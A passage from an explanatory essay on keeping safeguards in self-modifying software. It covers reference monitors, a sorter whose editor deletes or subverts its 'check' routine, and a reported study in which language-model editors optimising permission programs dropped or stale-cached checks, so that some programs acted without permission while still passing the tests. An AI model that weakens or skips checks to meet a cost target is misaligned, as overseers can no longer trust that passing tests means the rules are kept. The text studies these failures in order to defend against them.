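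According to Anderson, adding security to a finished system would not work. Every known team of testers that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have shown only that nobody knew whether the system was secure. The report instead proposed what became known as a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use protected data. It must meet three conditions:

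- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Locking a file deals only with tampering. Suppose the sorter has a locked routine called `check`, which stops the program if any item in a list is greater than the next. The editor can rewrite everything else, including these lines:

```
y = sort(x)
check(y)
output y
```

One possible rewrite deletes the second line. The text of `check` is unchanged, but the program no longer calls it. If the sorter's judge counts every comparison the program makes, it will accept this rewrite, because the test lists all still come out in order and a list of n items now takes n − 1 fewer comparisons. The check is useful only when the solver makes a mistake, and the solver makes none on the judge's tests.

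Another rewrite stores the numbers as text, which many programming languages compare alphabetically. The program still calls `check`, and `check` still tests whether each item is greater than the next. But "greater" now means later in alphabetical order, so `check` accepts the list 100, 20, 3 as sorted. The judge's own lists would reveal the mistake, because the program now puts 10 before 2, but only if the judge compares numbers independently. If it uses the program's comparison, both tests miss the mistake.

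The designer can prevent the first rewrite from doing harm by making `check` the only code that can output a list. The solver must then pass its result to `check`, however much the editor has changed the solver. Sha's sorting version of the Simplex architecture uses a verified swap operation for the same purpose. To prevent the second problem, the designer would also have to protect the comparison routine and the number format. This would make the protected part larger and harder to verify, and would stop the editor from adopting a faster format.

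### Failures of the goal, the judge and the link

A safeguard can be lost in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. The goal fails if the program starts to pursue something else, as the hedonistic chess agent does. The judge, or a similar check, fails if the program changes it, skips it or ignores its result. The link between the goal and the check fails if both stay the same but passing the check no longer means that the program is meeting the goal, as when the sorter stores numbers as text or an agent uses the delusion box.

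Locking the judge prevents the program from changing it, but does not maintain the link. A language model's safety training can lose its effect in a similar way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents which learn from their own experience often develop unintended unsafe behaviour, even when they use a leading model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. Adding memories does not change a model's weights, so the safety training can remain in place while the agent's behaviour gets worse.

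### What happened to permission checks

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports experiments that help separate these failures. The programs tested carry out requests that need permission, such as opening a session, writing a file, using a tool or acting on a user's consent. Each run starts with a correct program. In every generation, a frozen language model writes two new versions, usually with instructions to reduce the cost of running the program and keep all the permission rules. A separate record of the program's actions shows whether it did anything without permission and whether it completed the work it was allowed to do, so a program cannot pass by refusing everything.

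In one experiment, a full permission check takes 12 units of work, while looking up a permission's version number takes 1. A program can therefore save work by storing the result of a check and reusing it until the version number changes. This works as long as every change to the permission also changes the number. It fails if Ann's permission comes from Bob and Bob loses his. Ann then loses hers too, but her version number stays the same, so the program keeps using the outdated result.

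In 72 runs, the researchers introduced dependencies of this kind after four generations, when the programs had passed every test so far. Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then acted without permission. Those optimised by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead not to do work that was permitted, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All 72 original programs also stayed correct, because they checked the actual permission each time.

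Here the link had failed, since passing the old tests no longer meant obeying the rules. The researchers then supplied new tests that covered the dependency. They varied whether the system used the new tests or its stored results from the old ones, both for choosing which program to edit and for choosing which one to run. These are the results after six more generations:

| Choosing what to edit | Choosing what to run | Unsafe programs | Fully correct programs |
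|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 32 |
| New tests | Old results | 22 | 32 |
| Old results | New tests | 0 | 72 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 72 |

Using the new tests to decide what to edit made no difference if the system still used old results to decide what to run. In most of the unsafe cases, a new version that passed the new tests was already available.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source system that also keeps an archive of programs. In 22 of 48 runs, stored scores kept an unsafe program in use up to the hundredth edit, even though each archive contained a correct alternative. One such program, from the third edit, had a stored score of 0.108 and ranked above correct versions from the ninth and thirteenth edits, even though it scored 0 on the new tests.

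When the researchers updated the stored scores and let the search continue, none of the 48 final programs was unsafe on the new tests. On a separate set of tests that combined events in unfamiliar ways, 3 were still unsafe, compared with 25 without the update. Updating the scores made the system act on the judge's current verdict, but the tests still missed some rule violations.

### Rejecting a change is not enough

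A system can detect a failure and still keep running the program that failed. This can happen under a rule that rejects both new versions and keeps the current program when all three fail their tests. In a follow-up study of 198 runs, 45 still had an unsafe program in use at some point after full testing had begun. These runs spent a total of 346 generations in this state, and each time the rule had kept the previous generation's program unchanged. All but one of those generations came from runs with Qwen3 Coder.

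The system can instead go back to the original program, or to any earlier version that passes the current tests. Passing older tests is not enough, because the rules may have changed since. If no version passes, the system can pause until the editor produces one that does.

Giving the editor a better starting point also helps. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and gave three models six generations to repair them. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with 1 when they edited the original program. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 either way. The starting point may therefore matter less with better editors, but an unsafe program can still do harm while it is being repaired.

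### The cost of keeping the safeguards

The main study compared several methods over 12 generations, with 288 runs of each:

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, with partial tests at first | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, with partial tests at first | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
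| Run all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Go back to a version that passes the current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

The largest saving in computation came partly from skipping necessary checks. With the first method, 60 of the 61 changes that made a safe consent program unsafe also reduced the computation it needed. The editor was instructed to preserve the permission rules, but weakening them saved computation, just as deleting the call to `check` does in the sorter.

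Blocking actions as they happen comes closest to a reference monitor, because the rewritten code can't bypass the check. It prevented every unauthorised action, but 35 of the 288 programs still made other mistakes, such as failing to do permitted work, which a monitor can't make them do.

The savings in the table leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next replaces it, testing costs more than it saves. At 100 batches per version, running all the tests from the start still reduced the total cost by about 37%.

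The design of these experiments favoured the safeguards in some respects. People supplied a correct original program, the permission rules and the tests, and the agents could not change any of them, so we can learn little from the results about whether an agent would keep a goal that it could rewrite. The editor was also frozen, so nobody knows whether the same methods would work with an editor that improves itself.

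In other respects, the tasks may exaggerate the danger, because they made permission checks use a lot of resources and so rewarded programs for avoiding them. Zhang and colleagues also let models rewrite how airline and retail assistants use their conversation history, then tested whether the assistants would act after a customer had withdrawn permission. With the method that edits the current program, the assistants proposed an unauthorised action in 16 of 168 tests before any rewriting and in 14 of 168 after six generations.
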